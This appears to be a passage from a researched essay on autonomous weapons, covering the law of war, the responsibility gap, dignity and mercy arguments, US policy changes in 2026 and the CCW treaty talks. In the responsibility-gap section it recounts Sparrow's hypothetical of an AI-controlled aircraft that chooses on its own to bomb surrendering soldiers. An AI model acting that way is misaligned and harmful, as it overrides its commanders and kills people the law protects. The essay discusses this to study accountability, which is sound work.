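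| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Would the harm to civilians be excessive compared with the military advantage? | Consider who is near this target now | Estimate who will be near targets that nobody has found yet |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Is there a feasible way to check further, or to endanger fewer civilians? | Check again, wait or call off the attack | Set limits, and rely on them |
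| Protection of those hors de combat (Article 41) | Has this person surrendered or become unable to fight? | Watch what the person does | Unknowable, because it may not have happened yet |

Under Article 52, an object is a military target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action. Destroying it must also offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Judging a whole class of objects in advance therefore works best when they are military by nature. An air-defence radar will still be an air-defence radar in five hours. But a lorry becomes a target through its use, which may change from carrying shells to carrying flour within the same day.

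An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one (Article 50). A soldier in doubt can wait or look again. With a drone, whoever sets the score at which the software accepts a match decides beforehand how much doubt is acceptable for everyone the drone will encounter.

Proportionality is harder to judge for a class of targets than for a single target, because an average can hide the worst case. Suppose nine of the ten enemy radars in the valley stand on empty hillsides, and the tenth is on the roof of a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill ten residents. The average is one civilian death per radar, which a commander might accept. But a missile crew looking at the tenth radar would probably refuse to fire. If the ICRC is right that every strike is a separate attack, the nine strikes that harm no civilians do not make the tenth lawful. The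 military advantage can change too, since destroying a radar is worth more before the helicopters fly past it than after they have landed.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A bullet can't be stopped once fired, but it arrives within about a second, and the missile in the earlier example arrives within 400 seconds. The drone may fly for five hours, during which many reasons to cancel the attack could emerge, but nobody is watching for them. Attackers who can choose between targets of similar value must also choose the one that endangers civilians least. A crew that knows of two radars can pick the one further from the village. The drone attacks whichever it detects first, unless its programmers have found a way to make it take the village into account.

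Article 41 protects people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told AFP that a fighter may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's activation and its shot, and that the weapon may not be able to take this into account. Better planning cannot solve this problem, so either a person or machine must check whether the target is protected at the time of the strike, or the commander must use the weapon only where nobody is likely to surrender to it.

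### Rules for commanders, not for devices

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks many critics misread these rules. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review), he argues that the law binds the people who fight, not their equipment. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, so the person who throws it has to. A drone that sometimes mistakes farm machinery for tanks is therefore not illegal in itself, but there are places where a commander may not use it.

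Wood applies the same reasoning to surrender. The law protects only those who clearly express their intention to surrender, for example by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, so soldiers do not have to guess what the enemy secretly intends. Wood says that machines can recognise such patterns reliably and that some already do. The duty to spare the wounded depends on what the attacker can find out. Soldiers clearing a trench may see that a man can no longer fight, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to. Under the Rendulic Rule, a principle from one of the Nuremberg trials, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

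If duties depend on the available information, an army could reduce them by buying drones with poor cameras. Article 57 partly prevents this by requiring all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. A commander who has a better drone at hand may have to use it, but the article is less help if the army never bought one.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. Suppose that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise uniforms and shoot the soldiers, but would also shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the law would require using the drone, not merely permit it, since it would kill fewer civilians.

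You could object that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood answers that in both cases the attacker directs the weapon at the headquarters. The drone does not "attack" anyone in the legal sense, because only people can attack, and a machine just carries out a process.

Wood's conclusion seems right for this building, but mainly because a person has chosen the building. The drone is limited to a few floors and probably a few minutes, and the attacker knows roughly who is inside. Article 51 forbids attacks not directed at "a specific military objective". The headquarters clearly is one, but it is less clear that "any radar in the valley" is. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks, and that commanders must know what their weapons do badly and which civilians are nearby. So Wood's reading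 also requires someone to make the judgements in the table. If nobody makes them at the strike, the commander must make them at launch, and must not launch if that is impossible.

### The responsibility gap

Some critics argue that nobody would be to blame for what an autonomous weapon did. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. The AI has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, but it is unclear whom a court should try when an AI made the decision.

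Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would do once it had learned from experience. The commander did not order the bombing and could not control the machine's choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". Sparrow therefore concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

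Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against his argument. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and used them as soldiers. Hardly anyone doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings by these children, along with the adults who armed them and led them into battle. Giving a dangerous task to a person or machine that is only nearly competent is negligent.

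For less independent machines, Simpson and Müller divide responsibility as people do for a bridge. Regulators set how reliable it must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge meant for five tons, the driver is at fault. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, nobody may be to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money. In the same way, a regulator might accept a weapon that killed one civilian for every 100 fighters. If everyone had followed the rules, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death, although someone might still owe compensation.

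So a smaller gap remains, which Simpson and Müller consider acceptable on two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam above a village. The villagers face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods the dam prevents.

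The comparison is persuasive for a single mission, but less so for a whole war or the decision to start one. If a country with autonomous weapons attacked places where it would never have sent soldiers, civilians could face more risk overall, even if each attack was safer than before. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) says that nobody can tell whether such weapons would lead to more wars, but that they might encourage small, secret attacks with little public scrutiny.

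Another answer is for a person of high enough standing to agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the machine does. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. It weakens Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to blame commanders for acts they could not control, because this person would have volunteered. It might also make senior officers more cautious, but it would not help them predict what the machine will do.

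States can also pay compensation. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base without permission in 2012 and shot dead more than a dozen Afghan civilians. The United States compensated the families, although Bales had acted alone and outside the chain of command.

The responsibility gap affects fewer weapons than you might expect, because Sparrow's argument is about machines that form and revise their own aims. He says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. Using a weapon that is merely unpredictable is like firing artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. By this standard, a commander who launches a Harpy is responsible for the radar it hits. Wood (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing such weapons to an office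 thermostat that adapts to its owner's clothes. If the owner forgets that a sick colleague is coming and the room is too cold, the owner is at fault, even if nobody could change the settings after the morning. The analogy is reasonable for a weapon with narrow limits, although a commander knows much less about an enemy valley than the owner knows about the office.

Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem arises when a person has the final say but relies on a machine's advice. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI system. The legal adviser gets 30 of those seconds. The officer neither built nor reviewed the system but is clearly responsible for the strike, even if nobody had time to judge the target properly.

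### Dignity

Other critics think it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose to kill a person, even if a court could find someone to blame. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody may hand over the decision to kill to an automated process, because that decision requires human judgement. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being should decide to use lethal force and feel the weight of that decision. Gisel told AFP in November 2026 that weapons that target people reduce a human being to data, and that a machine process then decides who lives and who dies.

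In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) makes the related objection that killing with autonomous weapons fails to express respect for enemy soldiers, or even expresses disrespect. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

Leveringhaus separates two choices in an attack with an autonomous weapon. A person makes the large choice to attack enemy soldiers in a certain area, and the machine makes only the small choice to hit one soldier rather than the two next to him. When a mortar crew fires at an enemy position, the best explanation for why one soldier died and another lived may be where each happened to be at the time. The difference between the crew and the machine can't be that the crew appreciates the value of life, because NATO pilots in the 1999 Kosovo war probably weren't thinking about the people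 below when they released bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates they had been given.

This is a good reply if you already accept mortars and high-altitude bombing. You could instead conclude that these are also an affront to dignity, but Leveringhaus points out that this would be an argument for pacifism rather than against autonomous weapons specifically.

The drone still differs from the shell in that it kills a person because of how that person looks or moves, while the shell kills whoever is nearby. Someone could program a drone to hunt men between 16 and 50, which is impossible with a shell. That would be monstrous, but the people who wrote the target profile would be to blame, and human soldiers have carried out such orders too. The dignity argument is therefore a weak reason to treat the drone differently from artillery. It is a stronger objection to the drone when the alternative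 is a rifle, or a missile whose crew have seen the person they are about to kill.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might eventually commit fewer war crimes than people. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and because it has no life to protect, it can wait for better evidence about the target before firing. He does not say that current machines can do this, and acknowledges that engineers would first have to solve difficult problems in recognising targets.

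If Arkin is right, refusing to use such robots would cost civilian lives, and the arguments about responsibility and dignity would have to outweigh those lives, so his claim needs good evidence. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would be safer for civilians, and note that Arkin and the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey give opposite estimates.

The claim combines two ideas that need different evidence. The first, that a machine will not kill in anger, is almost certainly true, but an angry person could still send a drone to massacre people at a market. The second, that machines will recognise lawful targets better, can be settled only by tests, not by reasoning about emotions. Suppose that human soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 1% of engagements. A machine would need about 300 independent engagements without such an error before we could be 95%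 confident that it was better, or about 470 if it made one. The human rate is also hard to establish, since witnesses and armies often disagree about who was a civilian. A good record in one place may also not carry over to another, as the earlier tests of vehicle recognition showed.

It also matters what an autonomous weapon replaces. Leveringhaus expects that such weapons will not take over most of the work of soldiers who fight people, because machines cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians. A robot that feels no anger would do little to prevent massacres by infantry if the infantry is still there. A drone that hunts radars would mostly replace missiles and bombs, whose crews are far from the fighting and have less cause for panic or rage. Comparing the drone with a frightened soldier is therefore of little relevance, and its supporters should instead have to show that it hits fewer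 wrong targets than a missile would.

Leveringhaus puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons. This seems fair, because they would impose a new risk on civilians who have not agreed to it. But critics who say machines will always be worse also need evidence, especially where the machine only has to recognise a missile flying at a ship.

### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus's own argument is that human agency includes the ability to refuse, which disappears when nobody is present at the moment of force. Soldiers sometimes let a lawful target go, and they have often declined to fire at the enemy even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon that finds a match will strike.

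Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 US directive, has described an example from 2004, when he was in a US Army Ranger sniper team in the Afghan mountains near Pakistan. A farmer spotted the team, and the soldiers expected fighters to come. Instead, according to Freethink, a girl of perhaps five or six walked out of the village with two goats. She circled the soldiers slowly, looking at them, and they could hear a radio. They realised she was reporting their position to the Taliban.

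The soldiers did not shoot her, though Burt (2018), in a review of Scharre's book *Army of None*, explains that the law allowed them to, because anyone who takes part in hostilities becomes a lawful target, whatever their age. *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* (Stanford News) says the rules of war would have labelled her an enemy combatant. More exactly, Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so she would have regained her protection once she stopped.

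Scharre has said that an autonomous weapon would have killed the girl (Michigan Public, 2018), but that depends on the weapon. One designed to detect rifles would have ignored a child with goats. Wood notes that acting as a lookout can count as taking part in hostilities, but suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence otherwise. A crude weapon might therefore have spared her because it could not identify what she was doing. A weapon would be more dangerous if it could identify her as a spotter and was programmed to attack everyone the law allows. Scharre's team did not need a rule against shooting children, but programmers would have to think of one beforehand.

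Leveringhaus considers three objections. The first is that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, so a machine that kills them may do them no wrong. Leveringhaus agrees, but replies that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, and that pity and mercy are good reasons not to kill. The second is that it may be too late to worry about this, because modern weapons have already separated soldiers so far from their victims. Leveringhaus answers that a bomber pilot still has to press the button. The third is that if autonomous weapons saved many lives, this might be worth the loss of mercy. Leveringhaus accepts that it might, so the argument only raises the standard the weapons must meet.

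Soldiers can also use their discretion to act worse than their orders, as Bales did when he murdered civilians. These objections leave out such cases, and it would be a mistake to count only those in which soldiers were kinder than their orders.

How much room each weapon leaves for mercy depends on when a person can last refuse to attack and what they know by then.

| Weapon | Last chance to refuse | What the person usually knows |
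|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Just before the shot | Who the target is and what they are doing |
| Wire-guided missile | Just before impact | What the target is doing, as seen through the sight |
| Missile locked on before launch | At launch | Which vehicle, but perhaps not who is inside |
| Artillery shell | When the crew fires | A position, and perhaps nobody in particular |
| Searching drone | At launch, perhaps hours before the strike | A type of target and an area |

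A commander can refuse to launch the drone out of concern for whoever might be in the valley, but cannot decide to spare one particular person, because nobody has found that person yet. An artillery crew is often in a similar position, but its shells land within a minute or two, and an observer who can see the target may call off the next ones. The argument therefore distinguishes the drone quite clearly from a rifle and less clearly from a missile. The difference between the drone and artillery is mostly the time between the decision and the strike.

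### When the target is a radar or a ship

The ICRC's proposed ban would not cover weapons that attack only objects, unless the weapons are unpredictable. Leveringhaus thinks armies will mainly use autonomous weapons against things that machines can identify more easily, such as tanks, radars and submarines. How many of the objections remain if the weapon attacks only objects?

It matters whether a target has people inside. A missile in flight has no crew, so shooting it down raises no question of surrender, or of mercy or dignity for a victim. The gun could still hit something else, or debris could fall on someone, but these serious risks apply to any air defence.

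A weapon that recognises only a tank or a warship still kills the crew inside. Its software has not reduced these people to data, since it holds no data about them, but that may not matter much to the crew. If it is wrong for a machine to choose which person dies, it is hard to see why it would be right when that person is inside a military vehicle.

There are better reasons to treat people and vehicles differently. Civilians rarely drive tanks, but they look much like fighters who are out of uniform. A tank's crew can also surrender by climbing out and walking away with their hands up, and a weapon that attacks only tanks will not attack them. A soldier on foot still matches the profile of a person after surrendering, so the weapon may attack unless its software can recognise surrender. Leaving the vehicle works less well at sea, where the crew cannot simply walk away. Wood notes that ships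 can signal surrender by lowering their flags, but a seeker that measures radar reflections would not detect this.

Proportionality and precautions are hardly easier to apply when the target is an object. A strike on the radar on the block of flats still endangers the residents. Gisel gave a similar example of a loitering munition that finds an enemy radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. The radar may match the target profile and be a lawful target, but the strike may still be illegal because of what surrounds the radar, which the profile doesn't cover.

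For weapons that attack objects, Leveringhaus worries most about accidents. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, even though nobody had programmed it to target people, and it is unclear how its owners could regain control of it if it were hidden somewhere in the ocean. Leveringhaus considers it reckless to deploy an unpredictable weapon in most places where states have fought in the past 25 years, though perhaps not in extremely remote ones. This objection depends on how likely the weapon is to hit the wrong thing and how many people are within its reach, so it applies equally to an unreliable missile or an old minefield.

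## How much discretion do states allow?

The law of war sets out what commanders must judge before an attack, but not how many of the open choices they may leave to a weapon. A few governments have written their own policies on this, starting with the United States in 2012.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

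The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment changes with the surroundings. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgment means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies the valley and then launches a drone to look for radars may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if the drone picks the radar.

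The phrase restricts little by itself, and the senior review restricts more. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them for use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second.

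Before development, the officials check the design and the plans. The way the weapon selects targets must account for the risk to everything that is not a target, and the planned tests must include an enemy who tries to fool it. Before fielding, tests must have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be watching for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

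The Department of Defense sets no fixed limit on unintended attacks. It wants them reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which an army could reach only by never attacking. This is sensible, but it leaves officials to decide whether a weapon may wrongly flag one civilian vehicle in 5,000 or one in 50.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through only the ordinary approval process:

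| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on before launch | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx protecting a crewed ship from missiles | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends against objects |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed ship | No | A similar exemption covers deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Jammer that picks enemy radios by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
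| Drone searching for radars to destroy | Yes | It selects targets and is not defending anything |
| Sentry gun that selects people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |

The exemption for uncrewed ships is harder to justify than the one for crewed ships, because no sailors will die if the gun fires too late. The remaining justification is that an operator can stop the gun and that it does not select people as targets.

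An approval covers only the weapon the officials examined. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, it needs a new review. In principle, this includes a software update that lets a drone with little discretion decide much more for itself, but someone still has to decide whether the change is substantial.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define such a need or limit how long a waiver lasts. However, a waiver removes only the senior review, so the weapon must still go through testing and its users must obey the law of war.

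### What the directive does not require

Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and says it leaves out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose. It also does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. The Congressional Research Service likewise corrects news reports that American policy prohibits these weapons.

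Officials have helped spread the confusion by promising a human in the loop themselves. Horowitz thinks they often mean that some commander always authorises the use of force, which is true of any weapon. The promise is more specific for nuclear weapons, where a 2022 policy review committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

The United States also rejects "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners prefer. According to Horowitz, the phrase implies more supervision than many guided missiles receive, let alone unguided weapons. This objection is fair if "control" means being able to intervene until impact, since nobody can do that with a bullet, but it is weaker if "control" means choosing the target, as a soldier with a rifle does.

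Horowitz gives the example of a future missile that flies into an area with no communications, where nobody can recall it, then switches on its seeker and uses image recognition to find an aircraft. A commander has authorised the attack and an operator has launched the missile, as with today's air-to-air missiles, so Horowitz sees the smarter seeker as the only difference. The example doesn't specify whether the operator had picked a particular aircraft. If so, the missile is doing what lock-on-after-launch missiles already do. If the operator fired it at whatever enemy aircraft might be there, the missile also chooses which aircraft to hit.

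In another of Horowitz's examples, an uncrewed jet has permission to attack enemy bombers and launches missiles when it identifies them. The commander has chosen only a type of target, but Horowitz still finds human judgment in the decision to send the jet and holds the commander responsible. By that standard, almost any deliberate launch involves human judgment. That leaves the senior officials to decide, for each weapon, whether the level of human judgment is appropriate.

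How much discretion states allow a weapon is likely to depend on the target. Horowitz expects that showing a weapon can recognise ships and aircraft will be easier than showing it can tell whether a person is a combatant. An autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to test, because it could encounter so many different situations.

It is unclear whether American forces use any autonomous weapons for attack rather than defence. Just Security found no reports that they do and no direct statement that they do not. A Pentagon official came close to making such a statement in June, telling Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. The Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously in automatic mode, so the official presumably did not count its software as AI.

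### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon has not published the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it. A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

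The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That goes further than the directive, but a press statement is easier to abandon. The new chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any system, so a completely autonomous one would still need the two senior reviews, an exemption or a waiver.

President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered a new directive, on 5 June. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No new directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest publicly available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not released.

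The memorandum leaves unclear how much the new directive will allow. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. It also wants military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and correct it when necessary. If applied strictly to weapons, this requirement would be tougher than the present directive, because nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its radio link. Under a looser reading, the military could comply by studying the results afterwards and correcting the software before the next flight.

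Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also wants to forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

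Requiring that a person be able to intervene would be a large change. The directive lets a drone decide whether to strike after contact is lost, whereas the bill, read literally, would still let a person make that choice. The records would also help investigators, who can rarely tell from wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House narrowly passed its own version of the bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill that month to protest the war with Iran, and it had not moved by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

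The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use far more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department aims to send the president a candidate by 7 January and to have the command working in basic form by 1 October 2027.

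According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create such a command and then notify Congress, but the buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Support for that looks doubtful, judging by the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The plan does not change what a weapon may decide, and many uncrewed weapons have a remote pilot. But it could strain the reviews, because three senior officials can examine a few new weapons a year more carefully than they can examine dozens.

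### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has tools that run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that American forces have used in operations against Iran. It asked for a contract that ruled out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hegseth replied that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

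On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic sued. The label is meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

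Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. NSPM-11, which came out after the dispute began, states the government's reasons most clearly. It says that no company may be able to disable, degrade or change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

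The government has good reason not to want a supplier switching off a tool in the middle of a war. But a promise to stay within the law would not have given Anthropic what it asked for, because neither the law of war nor the directive forbids autonomous weapons as such. The directive already incorporates Amodei's point about reliability in principle. If Claude is too unreliable to select targets, a weapon that relies on it should fail the Pentagon's own tests, and Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little. Much of the dispute is therefore about who judges reliability. Anthropic knows the model better, but the military knows the weapon and the battlefield better, and only the military can waive its review.

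The disputed term "fully autonomous" was also imprecise. The directive does not use it, and a clause against fully autonomous weapons might or might not cover command software that picks targets for simple drones. In early June, AP still described the matter as a dispute and reported no ruling in the lawsuit.

### Britain, China, Russia and NATO

In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, without defining autonomous weapons. Like the American phrase, this wording allows a ship's gun more freedom than a drone over a town, but it sets no specific limit for either.

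China returned to its five criteria in a 2022 paper for the CCW talks. It called weapons that meet the criteria unacceptable, and described acceptable ones as staying under human control, so that people can suspend them at any time. A Harpy searching for radars without a radio link fits neither description, because it does not attack indiscriminately but nobody can suspend it. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about weapons like this, which China's paper does not clearly classify as acceptable or unacceptable.

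Russia has said at the same talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. On that view, only Russia can decide whether its V2U drones may choose their own targets, as long as their users obey the law of war.

In 2021 NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including that people should be able to take steps such as switching a system off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. The Pentagon has a nearly identical principle, which the directive applies to weapons. Horowitz nevertheless sees no obstacle to a missile that nobody can overrule after launch. So the principle probably restricts the design of a weapon and the decision to keep using it more than it restricts any single flight.

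### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or explain. It also wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended restricting all other autonomous weapons. It would limit them to targets such as objects that are military by nature, and limit how long, over how large an area and on what scale they operate. It would also confine their use to certain situations, for example where no civilians are present, and require a supervisor who can step in and switch them off in time.

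The Phalanx could meet these conditions in the open ocean. The Harpy attacks a suitable type of target, but to meet them it would need a small search area, a short time limit, a valley without civilians and a working link to an operator. A Harpy that searches alone for hours would not meet the conditions, and neither would a drone that hunts soldiers, even in an empty desert.

A complete ban on targeting people could lead to more civilian deaths in some cases. In Wood's example of the enemy headquarters, a small drone that shoots people in uniform kills fewer civilians than a bomb would. The ICRC's rule would forbid the drone but not the bomb, although the law might then forbid attacking the building at all. But the rule is much easier to apply than one that depends on how well software recognises surrender. An inspector could check whether a weapon's target profiles include people without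 having to measure its error rate in every town where an army might use it.

"Unpredictable" is harder to define. The user of a Harpy can foresee that it will attack a radar but not which one. The ICRC cannot mean that users must always know the exact target, since by its own definition users of autonomous weapons do not. A workable rule would have to set a limit on uncertainty, and restricting the area and time of operation is probably the most practical way to do that.

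### The text of September 2026

States discuss a possible treaty through the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, whose members are diplomats representing their governments, despite the group's name. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on "elements of an instrument". The word "instrument" is deliberately vague and could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That is close to the American and ICRC definitions. The draft was provisional, since the group had agreed that no part was settled until the whole text was.

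The group adopted its final report, including the elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said 128 states had agreed.

That number overstates how much the states agreed. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, could therefore join the consensus without accepting that its weapons must change, while other states can read the same text as the beginning of a treaty.

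### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC says 163 of the UN's 193 member states supported it. Such resolutions are not binding, but the committee decides by majority, so a few opponents could not block this one. In the CCW, which works by consensus, a single state can block a decision.

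The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), campaigners had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports.

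A majority of states wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, which the conference left undecided.

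Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

Both reactions are reasonable. For the first time, the CCW's members have agreed to produce an instrument on these weapons, not just discuss what one might contain. But the experts will probably face the same objections in 2028, and any state that dislikes a binding protocol can still block consensus on it.

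### Why states disagree about a treaty

Supporters want rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that states were already testing and deploying them, and that widespread use could weaken legal restraints that protect civilians. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office said that weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them. A ban would not stop criminals directly, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles that might supply them.

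The law of war already covers every weapon, and some of the worst reported attacks would raise the same legal questions with a pilot at the controls. In Zaporizhzhia, for instance, people had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. But existing law does not specify how long a drone may search or how old a commander's information may be. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether a five-hour search over a valley with a few farms is lawful, and a treaty could give them a common answer.

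Britain fears that a ban would include weapons that could act alone but that Britain prevents from doing so. This fear is justified if a treaty defines banned weapons by what their hardware can do. A treaty based on how armies use the weapons would avoid the problem, but compliance would be much harder to check because an outsider cannot see which mode an operator selected.

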